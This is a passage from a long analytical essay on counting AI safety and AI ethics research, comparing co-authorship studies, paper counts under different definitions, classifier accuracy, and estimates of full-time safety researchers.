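| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a given safety author than to reach another ethics author. Anyone using this test to define a field would have to split up ethics before separating it from safety. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for same-group pairs is only one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

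The 21.5% may also be the wrong baseline. Shuffling labels among only the single-field authors should give about 18.6%, the average of the three five-step figures weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. The shuffle probably also included mixed authors, who tend to be better connected. If so, about three of the 4.6 points between 16.9% and 21.5% arise because single-field authors have fewer connections of every kind, and only the remaining 1.7 points would measure separation between the fields.

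A similar problem affects the claim that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure is 52.9% even when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Well-connected people lie on most of the shortest paths between any two groups in a network like this, so only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics.

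Roytburg and Miller add that when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero. It also fell to zero in versions of the network with shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Removing 100 people may have left none of the original 46. The rise in homophily from 83.1% to 90.7% after the removal of the 400 best-connected authors is better evidence that prominent authors connect the fields.

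None of these figures is compared with the same figure for another pair of neighboring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics. People write with nearby colleagues who work on the same problems, so almost any two subjects would show some separation. There may even be some within safety. For *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped 200 AI safety papers by 1,815 authors. Over 95% of the authors were in a single connected network, but academic and company researchers formed distinct clusters, and the students thought the field looked more like a "trading zone" between institutions than a unified field. They chose the papers by hand from reading lists and landmark works, and commenters on the post objected that 200 was too few. The results are still a reason not to demand more unity from a combined field than safety has on its own.

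Co-authorship is also a demanding test, since a safety researcher may read ethics papers every week, cite them and change her methods in response without ever co-writing a paper with an ethicist.

### Whether researchers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for that kind of contact in the papers themselves. They collected 3,555 papers that roughly represent the two fields, and had a language model read the 3,536 whose full text was available. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the authors address the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields. The integration score measures how far they bring the concerns of both fields into one framework. A score of 1 or 2 counts as low, which gives four modes:

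| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |

In radical confrontation, authors reject the other field's way of seeing the problem. An ethicist might argue that worries about losing control of AI assume deployed systems work better than they do. In critical bridging, authors engage with the other field's arguments and build something that serves both fields. In compartmentalized coexistence, they present the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing the other field's positions.

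Disengagement covers 95.4% of the papers, but this is not evidence of hostility or indifference. Papers that never mention the other field are classed as disengaged automatically, and these make up 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. Most of them have no obvious reason to mention it, as with a paper on a better way to handle mislabeled training data.

Sharing a method with the other field is not enough to keep a paper out of the disengaged class either. Under the language model's instructions, topical overlap alone earns an engagement score of 1, and techniques from both fields count for little on integration if they appear only as technical ingredients. If the hiring researcher from the previous section switched off a model's features for race, she would be using a safety technique on an ethics problem. But her paper would still be classed as disengaged unless she also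 wrote about safety as a field or explained why her result matters to both fields.

The choice of papers may make disengagement look more common than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put every paper in one field or the other and deliberately excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research. They call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields, but find it unclear how it differs from other safety work. They also note that their sample may miss discussion on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and social media, where people might argue about the other field more freely than in a conference paper.

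The scores for the rare modes are also uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Agreement was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where convinced, so the later figures are not independent checks. Scoring mistakes could easily change the count of bridging papers from 59 to 40 or 80, but they are unlikely to change the finding that explicit discussion of the other field is rare.

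### Shared and separate problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labeled the papers by the risks and remedies they cover, and by that measure the fields look much closer. Besides human values, both study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data and malicious use.

The two groups often ask different questions about the same problem. When a model is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers mostly study the loss of performance, while ethics researchers study whether the model becomes less fair. For models that anyone can download, safety researchers emphasize misuse, while ethics researchers emphasize who is liable for any damage.

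Other problems belong almost entirely to one group. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, and the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions. They also design systems with the people they affect, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers do almost all the work on self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems, and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. They also developed most methods for tracing a model's internal circuits.

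Even disengaged papers address risks and remedies associated with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up separate lists of risks and remedies for each field, and 28% of the entries they assigned to disengaged safety papers came from the ethics lists, while 17% of those they assigned to disengaged ethics papers came from the safety lists. Some of this overlap is an artifact, because both sets of lists contain near-duplicates such as robustness. But the overlap shows that researchers can work on much the same problem without discussing each other's field.

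Bridging papers, which engage with the other field, are more likely to deal with values. About 31% of them cover moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers covers robustness to attacks or unusual inputs, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. Counting only papers that explicitly connect the fields would therefore overrepresent philosophy and governance and miss most of the technical overlap.

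### What to put in the count

The evidence supports separate subtotals for safety and ethics, with mixed work on its own line. The way mixed work is classified affects author counts much more than paper counts. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, moving all 609 mixed papers into safety raises the safety paper total from 2,874 to 3,483, or 21%. Moving the mixed authors with two or more papers into safety nearly triples the safety author total, from 1,233 to 3,561.

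The share of papers counted as mixed also depends on the definition. Roytburg and Miller's keyword rule classifies 9.5% of the papers in their sample as mixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use a stricter test, which requires a paper to bring the concerns of both fields together, and 131 of the papers in their sample (3.7%) meet it. Among papers that match any of Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords, 17% also match an ethics keyword. Silva and Oduro (2026), who define safety more narrowly in *Whose Safety?*, found ethics vocabulary in 8.8% of safety papers.

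For authors, I would not use the rule that any overlap at all makes someone mixed.

If everyone who has published in both fields counts as mixed, a researcher with nine safety papers and one ethics paper falls in the same category as one with five of each. A threshold works better, such as requiring at least a quarter of a person's papers to be in each field. Under that rule, the first researcher counts as safety and the second stays mixed. The analyst can then repeat the count with thresholds of 10% and 40% to see how much the subtotals change.

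Another option is to split each author in proportion to their papers, so that the first researcher adds 0.9 to safety and 0.1 to ethics. The subtotals then add up to the number of authors. But splitting hides how many people work in both fields, because ten researchers who each divide their papers equally produce the same subtotals as five who work only in safety and five who work only in ethics. An analyst who splits authors should therefore also report how many work in both.

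A single total is also reasonable if its label is accurate. Roytburg and Miller's total of 20,690, for example, counts people who have published papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Labelling it "the AI safety community" would be inaccurate because 7,264 of those people have published only on ethics.

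## Counting research papers

Papers are the easiest unit to count, because conferences and databases publish lists of them. An analyst making a paper count has five things to do:

1. Choose a corpus, meaning the set of papers to search.
2. Define safety and ethics, with rules for borderline topics such as privacy.
3. Classify each paper, by hand or with a language model.
4. Validate the results by checking a sample against human judgment.
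5. Report a separate count for each definition.

Under three different definitions, the same ten conferences published 28, 2,182 or 6,408 relevant papers between 2020 and 2025.

### The 2% figure

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, making up 2% of AI research. ETO identified several prominent groups of articles, on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning and detecting inputs unlike the training data. None of these topics is specifically about catastrophe or loss of control.

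ETO deliberately chose a broad definition. Its *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". That covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing and alignment with human values. The hiring researcher's résumé study would count, and so would a paper on keeping an image classifier accurate on blurry photographs.

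The same definition leaves out arguments about what fairness means, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and indirect harms, such as the possibility that widespread use of AI will eventually destabilize some governments. Policy research is also less likely to qualify than technical research. ETO's count therefore differs from a narrow safety count with all of AI ethics added, because it omits parts of ethics and probably some work on catastrophic risk.

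The list of leading companies indicates what the count measures. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts and appliances, ranks eighth with 93 articles, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

ETO's staff could not read every AI article, so they trained a model to apply the definition. According to ETO's *Documentation*, they labeled 2,806 articles by hand and used some of them to develop 83 rules, most of which looked for keywords or similar clues. They then trained the model on labels that the rules produced. Its precision was 73.1%, which means that about 73 of every 100 articles it flagged really were about safety. Its recall was 79.8%, which means that it found about 80 of every 100 safety articles. An analyst who knows both rates can correct a total:

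corrected count = articles flagged × precision ÷ recall

For 30,000 flagged articles, the corrected count is about 27,500. The wrongly flagged articles and the missed ones nearly cancel out, so the total could be about right even though more than a quarter of the flagged articles don't belong in it.

This correction assumes that the test articles resemble the whole corpus, and they may not. ETO drew some of its hand-labeled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, where a flagged article is more likely to be a true match. Safety articles are rare in the whole corpus. If the model flagged 2% of all AI articles as safety research, but wrongly flagged 1% of the non-safety articles, about half of the flagged articles would be errors. Testing the classifier on a random sample of the full corpus would make a new count more reliable.

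Even careful readers disagree about which articles count as AI safety research. When other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, their labels matched the originals in only 75% of cases.

ETO has updated the figure since. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total at about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. The share was still about 2%, because AI research as a whole was also growing. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* then extended the data to 2024. The announcement gives no total for AI safety, but ETO's country figures imply one:

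- Authors at American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles.
- Authors at Chinese organizations contributed to 459,932 articles on AI of all kinds, which ETO gives as 25% of the total, so there were about 1.84 million AI articles.

The first total is about 3% of the second. ETO improved the database between updates, so part of the rise from 2% may not reflect any change in research.

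### How the 2% became a figure about extreme risk

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that "Only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety", citing ETO's data and a 2022 CSET report by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya. ETO's count includes research on gender bias and mislabeled data, so it does not show that 1% to 3% of AI research deals with extreme risks, although a reader could easily take the sentence that way in a paper about extreme risks.

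The sentence is defensible in context. It follows a complaint that humanity spends far less on making AI systems safe and "mitigating their harms" than on making them more powerful. Bengio and colleagues list reducing bias among the research challenges, and they ask companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use together, so a broad percentage suits their request.

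If safety research, broadly defined, makes up 2% of AI papers, that share is also a rough upper limit for research on extreme risks, which probably makes up less. Finding out how much less requires a different count. Using the 2% figure to estimate the number of papers on loss of control could give a result that is far too high.

Some journalists did note the distinction. Semafor's article on ETO's study, *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, said that the Georgetown researchers had used a definition of AI safety that covered more than existential risk.

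### Responsible-AI papers in the AI Index

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers on responsible AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found 992 of them at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%.

Responsible AI is an even broader category than ETO's. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), in the next edition of the Index, divides the subject into 14 dimensions, including fairness, privacy, explainability, environmental sustainability, accountability and safety. Its example of safety is an industrial control system that switches to manual control when readings go out of range. Few alignment researchers work on anything like this, though they would recognize the idea.

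The 2026 edition also added dimensions, including environmental sustainability and human oversight. Anyone combining paper counts from different editions into one series should first check that the counting rules stayed the same, because some of the apparent growth may come from the new topics.

### Counting the two fields separately

Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, is the most useful source for a paper count with separate totals for safety and ethics. They wanted to know how AI research deals with racism against Black people, and whether safety research was taking up the subject as the field grew. They classified every main-track paper from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language technology, and three on ethics and society. They collected 69,344 papers and kept the 69,290 that had a usable abstract.

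They defined AI ethics by harm to people and groups. Their definition of AI safety was narrower than ETO's and came from the risk policies of leading AI companies and from safety researchers' own agendas. It covered research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put robustness and explanation methods for ordinary models in a separate reliability class, and everything else in general machine learning.

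A language model sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, it read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of the four classes. Silva and Oduro told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a second reading could remove a wrongly included paper but not bring back a dropped one. This left 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

In the second stage, Silva and Oduro had a related model reread those papers with longer instructions and score how central the concern was, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. They dropped the papers that scored 1. For example, a paper on faster training that mentioned safety in its last sentence would be dropped. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, together 9.2% of the corpus. The second stage removed nearly a third of the safety candidates but less than a fifth of the ethics candidates. It could not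 move papers between fields, so a paper that started in the wrong field either stayed there or was dropped.

To validate the results, a model from another company classified samples of the same papers. The table shows how often the two models agreed, weighted to represent the whole corpus. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means the models agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

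| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Confirm that the concern is central enough | 85% | 0.46 |
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 85% | 0.70 |

Kappa falls when most papers get the same answer, and 77% of the candidates passed the confirmation step, so its low kappa may make the step look weaker than it is. One of the two researchers also read the papers on which the models disagreed. This researcher agreed with the study's own model in 29 of 34 cases on confirmation and in 12 of 30 on the first screen. All 18 of the model's mistakes on the first screen were papers it should have dropped but kept, and the second stage was meant to catch these.

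These checks are better than most, but only one person settled the disagreements, and nobody checked papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes would go unnoticed. The models also received only titles and abstracts. The totals are good enough to compare fields that differ by hundreds of papers, but not fields that differ by a few dozen.

Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities. This is partly because, under their rules, papers on bias in language models usually count as ethics. They acknowledge this and add a test that doesn't depend on how they classified the papers. Of the 254 safety and ethics papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the language of safety.

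Papers in the two fields also differ in what they study. Harm to people or social groups comes up in the abstracts of 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. About 1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. A count of safety papers that uses a definition this narrow is therefore a very poor measure of work on discrimination.

### Where privacy and explainability go

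Privacy and explainability are harder to classify than most topics because they could reasonably be counted in either field. The table compares three counts' rules for these and two other topics. The AI Index entries are based on the list of dimensions in its 2026 edition.

| Topic | ETO's safety count | AI Index | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Mostly out | In | Ethics |
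| Explanations for people affected by a decision | In | In | Ethics |
| Robustness of ordinary vision models | In | In | Neither (reliability) |
| Social bias in language models | In | In | Ethics, with exceptions |

Silva and Oduro classify privacy research by method. They count training a model so that it reveals little about any one person in its data as ethics, and attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety. A paper on training a chatbot not to repeat people's phone numbers would therefore count as ethics, while a paper on making the chatbot repeat them would count as safety, even though both address the same leak. This split may reflect which field the researchers see themselves in, but anyone measuring how much research protects privacy would have to add the two groups of papers together.

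They treat explainability differently. Research that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model, such as a small network that does addition. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision count as ethics, such as a tool that tells a loan applicant why the bank said no. Explanation methods for ordinary models count as reliability.

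These rules affect how a lot of papers are classified. Privacy accounts for 949 of the 4,226 ethics papers, and interpretability for 761 of the 2,182 safety papers. By contrast, only 31 ethics papers are mainly about explanations for affected people. The next table shows how changing one rule at a time affects the totals.

| Rule | Safety | Ethics | Both fields ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,182 | 4,226 | 2.9 |
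| Leave privacy out | 2,182 | 3,277 | 2.5 |
| Count privacy as safety | 3,131 | 3,277 | 2.0 |
| Leave interpretability out | 1,421 | 4,226 | 4.0 |

The privacy rule matters most at technical conferences. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, are about privacy, so a count that excludes privacy would miss them. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES are spread more widely across governance, accountability and public participation.

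A comparison with another study shows how much these choices matter. Roytburg and Miller, whose paper collection the previous section examined, put robustness, uncertainty and all explainability under safety. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of the same papers in their corpus and compared Roytburg and Miller's labels with their own first-stage classes. Each row below shows how Silva and Oduro classified the papers in one of Roytburg and Miller's categories.

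| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The studies mostly agree on ethics but not on safety. Only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety still counted as safety under the narrower definition. The share that would also pass the second stage is probably even lower, because the first stage was meant to be generous.

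Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer the broader definition close part of the gap by adding the reliability class to safety, which would recover another 31%. That would still leave out the almost one-third of papers classified as general machine learning. Many of these use safety words in another sense. In reinforcement learning, for example, a "conservative" method avoids actions for which it has little data, and its designers may only want better performance.

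For these 4,317 papers, the totals depend far more on how safety is defined than on how ethics is defined. Roytburg and Miller's labels, with explainability included, give 2,226 safety papers and 2,091 ethics papers. Silva and Oduro's first-stage labels give about 680 safety papers and 1,940 ethics papers. Safety and ethics together have 1.9 times as many papers as safety alone under the first set of labels, and 3.9 times as many under the second.

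### How much larger the broad count is

With the published totals, the broad count is 6,408 papers, or 2.9 times safety alone. That is a long way from orders of magnitude. A much larger ratio appears only if safety means research on a few specific dangers. Silva and Oduro gave each safety paper one main topic, and four of those topics are closest to the catastrophes that worry the field:

- scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims (14 papers)
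- evaluations of dangerous capabilities (11)
- control, meaning ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it tries to (2)
- biological risk (1)

These add up to 28 papers, or 0.04% of the corpus, and the broad count is about 229 times as large. Most of that ratio has nothing to do with ethics:

229 ≈ 78 (all safety ÷ the four topics) × 2.9 (safety and ethics ÷ all safety)

Counting all safety papers, instead of only those on the four topics, multiplies the total by 78, and adding ethics papers then multiplies it by 2.9. The choice of safety topics therefore changes the count by a much larger factor than including ethics does. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of the safety papers.

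The count of 28 papers is too fragile to show on its own that the field's published research largely neglects the catastrophes it warns about, though Silva and Oduro read it as a sign of this. Each paper is assigned only one main topic, so one that uses interpretability to detect a model's lies may be counted only under interpretability. The corpus also leaves out workshops, industry reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where evaluations of dangerous capabilities might well appear. If 28 of the other 2,154 safety papers belonged to the four topics, the ratio would halve, to 114.

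A less strict count could add other topics clearly connected to loss of control. These include scalable oversight (113 papers), which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and agent foundations (37), the theory of goal-directed systems. They also include monitoring (18) and model organisms (3), which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of corpus | Safety and ethics ÷ this count |
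|---|---|---|---|
| The four catastrophe topics | 28 | 0.04% | 229 |
| Those topics plus oversight, foundations, monitoring and model organisms | 199 | 0.3% | 32 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 3.1% | 2.9 |

The middle row is probably a better guide to research on catastrophe than the first, but it still depends on a judgment about which topics to count. Some interpretability papers are meant to help prevent an AI takeover, and some oversight papers are meant only to make a chatbot more accurate. Counting the work meant to prevent catastrophe would require reading a sample of papers in every topic and estimating the share with that aim. If 10% of the sampled interpretability papers qualified, for example, that would add 76 papers.

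The choice of conferences also changes the ratio of the broad count to the safety count, even with the definitions fixed. The three ethics conferences published about a third of the ethics papers but only 63 of the safety papers. Leaving them out lowers the ratio from 2.9 to 2.3. At those three conferences alone, the ratio is about 24.

All safety papers make up 3.1% of this corpus, slightly more than ETO's share, even though Silva and Oduro define safety much more narrowly. ETO divides by nearly every English-language AI article, including roughly 200,000 on uses in medicine, while Silva and Oduro divide by papers at ten leading conferences. Safety research is more common at those conferences than in AI research as a whole, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that ETO missed most of the field.

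### Growth depends on the definition

To judge whether a problem is becoming less neglected, we need to know how fast a field is growing as well as its size. The next table shows how much each field grew between 2020 and 2025. The last column adjusts for the growth of the conferences, which accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in number | Growth in share |
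|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold | 13-fold |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Both | 352 | 2,495 | 7.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold | – |

The combined figure is closer to ethics than to safety because it weights each field by its size in 2020:

growth of both = (safety's share in 2020 × safety's growth) + (ethics' share in 2020 × ethics' growth)

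Safety made up less than a tenth of the 352 papers in 2020, so even 38-fold growth in safety papers adds only about 3.6 to the growth multiple for all papers. A funder interested in safety would miss most of that growth by looking only at a broad count.

The 38-fold figure is also less precise than it looks, because the 2020 count was only 34 papers. If the true count was 46, the number of safety papers grew 28-fold, and if it was 22, the number grew 58-fold. The number clearly rose, but "more than 25-fold" would be a safer claim than an exact multiple.

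Because safety grew so much faster, the ratio of safety and ethics papers combined to safety papers alone fell from about 10 in 2020 to 1.9 in 2025. The 2.9 comes from adding up six years and describes neither the field in 2020 nor the field today, so anyone who quotes a ratio should give the years it covers.

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Over the same year, the AI Index count of responsible-AI papers rose by 286, compared with 420 for safety. The two counts cover different conferences, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the responsible-AI count alone would not have shown how quickly the number of safety papers was growing.

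A topic's share can also fall while the amount of research on it holds steady. Agent foundations dropped from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared, but the number of papers on it went from 6 to about 8.

Counts of safety papers can also grow because a method spreads beyond the field that developed it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies later adopted it to train chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that a rough count of preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributed the rise to the method becoming standard practice. An analyst who counted all of these as safety papers would record a 71-fold increase, although many of the later ones may be about improving products.

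### Preprints and forum posts

Conference counts miss a lot of writing. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes a dataset with 479 articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, 323 reports available only as PDFs, and 420 summaries from a newsletter on alignment. The dataset also draws on sources such as blogs, wikis and interview transcripts, and contains more than 53 million words in total. Much of this is commentary or summary, and some is included only for comparison with alignment research, so the total does not show how many papers the conference counts miss.

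The omission probably shrinks the narrowest counts by a larger factor than the broad ones. To take a made-up figure, suppose researchers had posted another 280 papers on the four catastrophe topics that were never presented at a conference. The count for those topics would rise elevenfold, from 28 to 308, but the broad count would rise by only 4%. The ratio of the broad count to the narrow one would fall from 229 to about 22. Ethics researchers also publish outside these conferences, in journals, books and reports from advocacy groups, so a fair correction would have to add their missing work too.

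Preprints are the easier gap to fill. Roytburg and Miller left them out partly because many authors post a paper online while a conference is reviewing it, so the same paper could count twice. ETO includes preprints but merges records that match on enough details, such as title and authors' surnames. An analyst could add preprints to a conference count in the same way and apply the same definitions to them.

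Forum posts are harder to count, because a post may contain a month's research or a few paragraphs of opinion. Listing them separately is better than adding them to the papers, because readers can see how much of the narrow count depends on them. The separate line should include only posts that report a new result or argument.

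## Counting people at safety organizations

To estimate how many people work on catastrophic risk from AI, analysts usually list organizations, estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on safety at each one, and add up the results. Stephen McAleese has published two detailed counts of this kind, which put the field at about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. 80,000 Hours cites the 2025 figure.

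### The 2022 count

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excludes short-term problems such as AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. It counts anyone doing AI safety work as a researcher and gives the total in full-time equivalents.

McAleese trusted organizations' own staff pages most, followed by what people at the organizations said, counts of authors, and LinkedIn. To count authors at OpenAI, for example, McAleese picked out the safety publications by hand and counted the people who wrote them. McAleese estimated that there were 277 technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones, who work on governance, policy or the field itself, and rounded the total of 363 up to 400.

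The largest row, labeled "Other", has 80 people. McAleese first counted authors on the AI Alignment Forum as if the forum were an organization. A commenter pointed out that four or five of the year's top authors already appeared under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in about the previous six months and kept only those, such as independent researchers and students, who didn't work at a listed organization.

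Each row also has a lower and an upper bound. McAleese added up the bounds to get a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers, which assumes that every row is too low at once or too high at once. If the errors in different rows are unrelated, they partly cancel:

error in the total = √(error in row 1² + error in row 2² + …)

This formula gives a range of about 200 to 375. But neither range allows for organizations that McAleese never found.

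Other 2022 estimates of much the same group were lower. McAleese lists figures of 100, 150 and 100 to 200 for technical researchers. The estimate of 100 came from multiplying ten research groups by ten people each. Estimates can therefore differ threefold even under a narrow definition.

80,000 Hours also began with a lower estimate, about 300 people across technical and non-technical work. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised it to 400 FTEs. That matches McAleese's total but doesn't independently confirm it, because Hilton's post links to McAleese's.

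### The 2025 count

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). His highest estimates for technical AI safety were 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at the non-profit evaluator METR and 30 at Google DeepMind. He estimated 15 at OpenAI.

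The text and the tables don't quite match. The text gives 49 non-technical organizations with 500 FTEs, but the non-technical table lists 45 with 489. The technical table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629, the figure in the text. The 645 may be left over from an earlier version that listed one organization, Apart Research, twice. Three of the technical organizations had closed by 2025, which leaves 604 FTEs. Across both tables, the rows for active organizations therefore add up to 1,093 FTEs, close to the published 1,100.

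The count grew from 363 to 1,093 in three years, or about 44% a year, but the two lists do not cover the same categories. The 2025 table has no equivalent of the 2022 table's "Other" row, which included more than a quarter of that year's technical researchers. If that row is excluded from the 2022 count, the number of technical researchers grew 3.1-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

The non-technical count has the opposite problem. Ten organizations in the 2025 table, with 107 FTEs between them, were founded before 2022 but did not appear in the earlier table. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, went from 4 FTEs to 25. Together these changes account for 128 of the 403 FTEs that the non-technical count gained. Some of that is probably real growth, since organizations hire people and take up new subjects, but up to a third of the increase could come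 from a broader list.

McAleese's growth curve for the years since 2010 is less reliable. It shows technical FTEs growing by 21% a year, but McAleese counted every organization at its 2025 size in each year since its founding, which inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One commenter remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, when the curve shows about 50, and McAleese agreed that the curve was too high.

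### Ethics organizations in the tables

Four organizations in the non-technical table do much or most of their work on ethics and the social effects of AI:

- the Leverhulme Centre (25 FTEs)
- the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies (15)
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on data and AI policy in Britain (15)
- Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (5)

They make up 60 of the 489 FTEs, or 12%. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, adds another 50. Some of its staff deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but the Act also covers ordinary uses of AI such as screening job applicants.

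Both tables omit other ethics organizations, such as DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, and Data & Society, a non-profit that studies the social effects of technology. They also leave out Microsoft, which has a large responsible-AI program.

No stated rule explains this pattern. The 2025 post doesn't define AI safety, and the 2022 definition, if it still applies, would exclude most of AI Now's work. 80,000 Hours describes the count as covering only organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety, but AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute don't present themselves that way. A rule that admitted any organization working on harms from AI would include both, but it would also include DAIR and Data & Society.

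McAleese tried to count only part of the staff at broad organizations. When a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on risks from very advanced AI, McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant share for each organization and might have guessed too high. Counting only part of the staff could explain why he gave Stanford's institute just five FTEs, but it doesn't explain as easily why he gave AI Now 15 and DAIR none.

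The next table shows how much these rows matter.

| Version of the 2025 count | Non-technical FTEs | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| All active organizations | 489 | 1,093 |
| Without the four ethics-leaning organizations | 429 | 1,033 |
| Also without the European AI Office | 379 | 983 |

Taking out the four organizations lowers the total by 5%, and taking out the European AI Office as well lowers it by 10%. Both corrections remove too many people, because some staff at all five probably work on catastrophic risk. If a quarter of the staff at the four ethics-leaning organizations do, removing only the other three quarters leaves a total of 1,048. The inconsistency is therefore a good reason to distrust the label on the count, but it barely changes the total. This problem alone doesn't require changing the estimate that about a thousand people work on existential risk from AI.

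Consistently including ethics institutes would change the total more than consistently excluding them. Adding ten more of AI Now's size would raise the total by 150 people, or 14%, and there is no obvious cutoff for which institutes to include.

### Why the total is probably too low

Most commenters who disagreed with the 2025 count thought it was too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the table lists at 10 FTEs, put the real figure at about 18. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The non-technical table includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but leaves out Anthropic, which also has policy staff.

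A bigger gap is the people who work on safety at organizations that aren't on the list. A university researcher who spends half her time on new alignment methods and half on ordinary language-model research should count as 0.5 under a strict FTE rule, but she isn't counted unless her group has its own row. In a comment on *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than the new organizations, so the true number "could be much higher".

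The number of published papers provides a rough check on this count. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers for 2025. If the average paper took its authors a combined six months of work, those papers would have required 641 FTEs. That is more than the total in the technical table, and many people in the table rarely publish at conferences. Six months is a guess, and at three months the papers would have required only 321 FTEs. Even so, the listed organizations probably didn't produce most of them.

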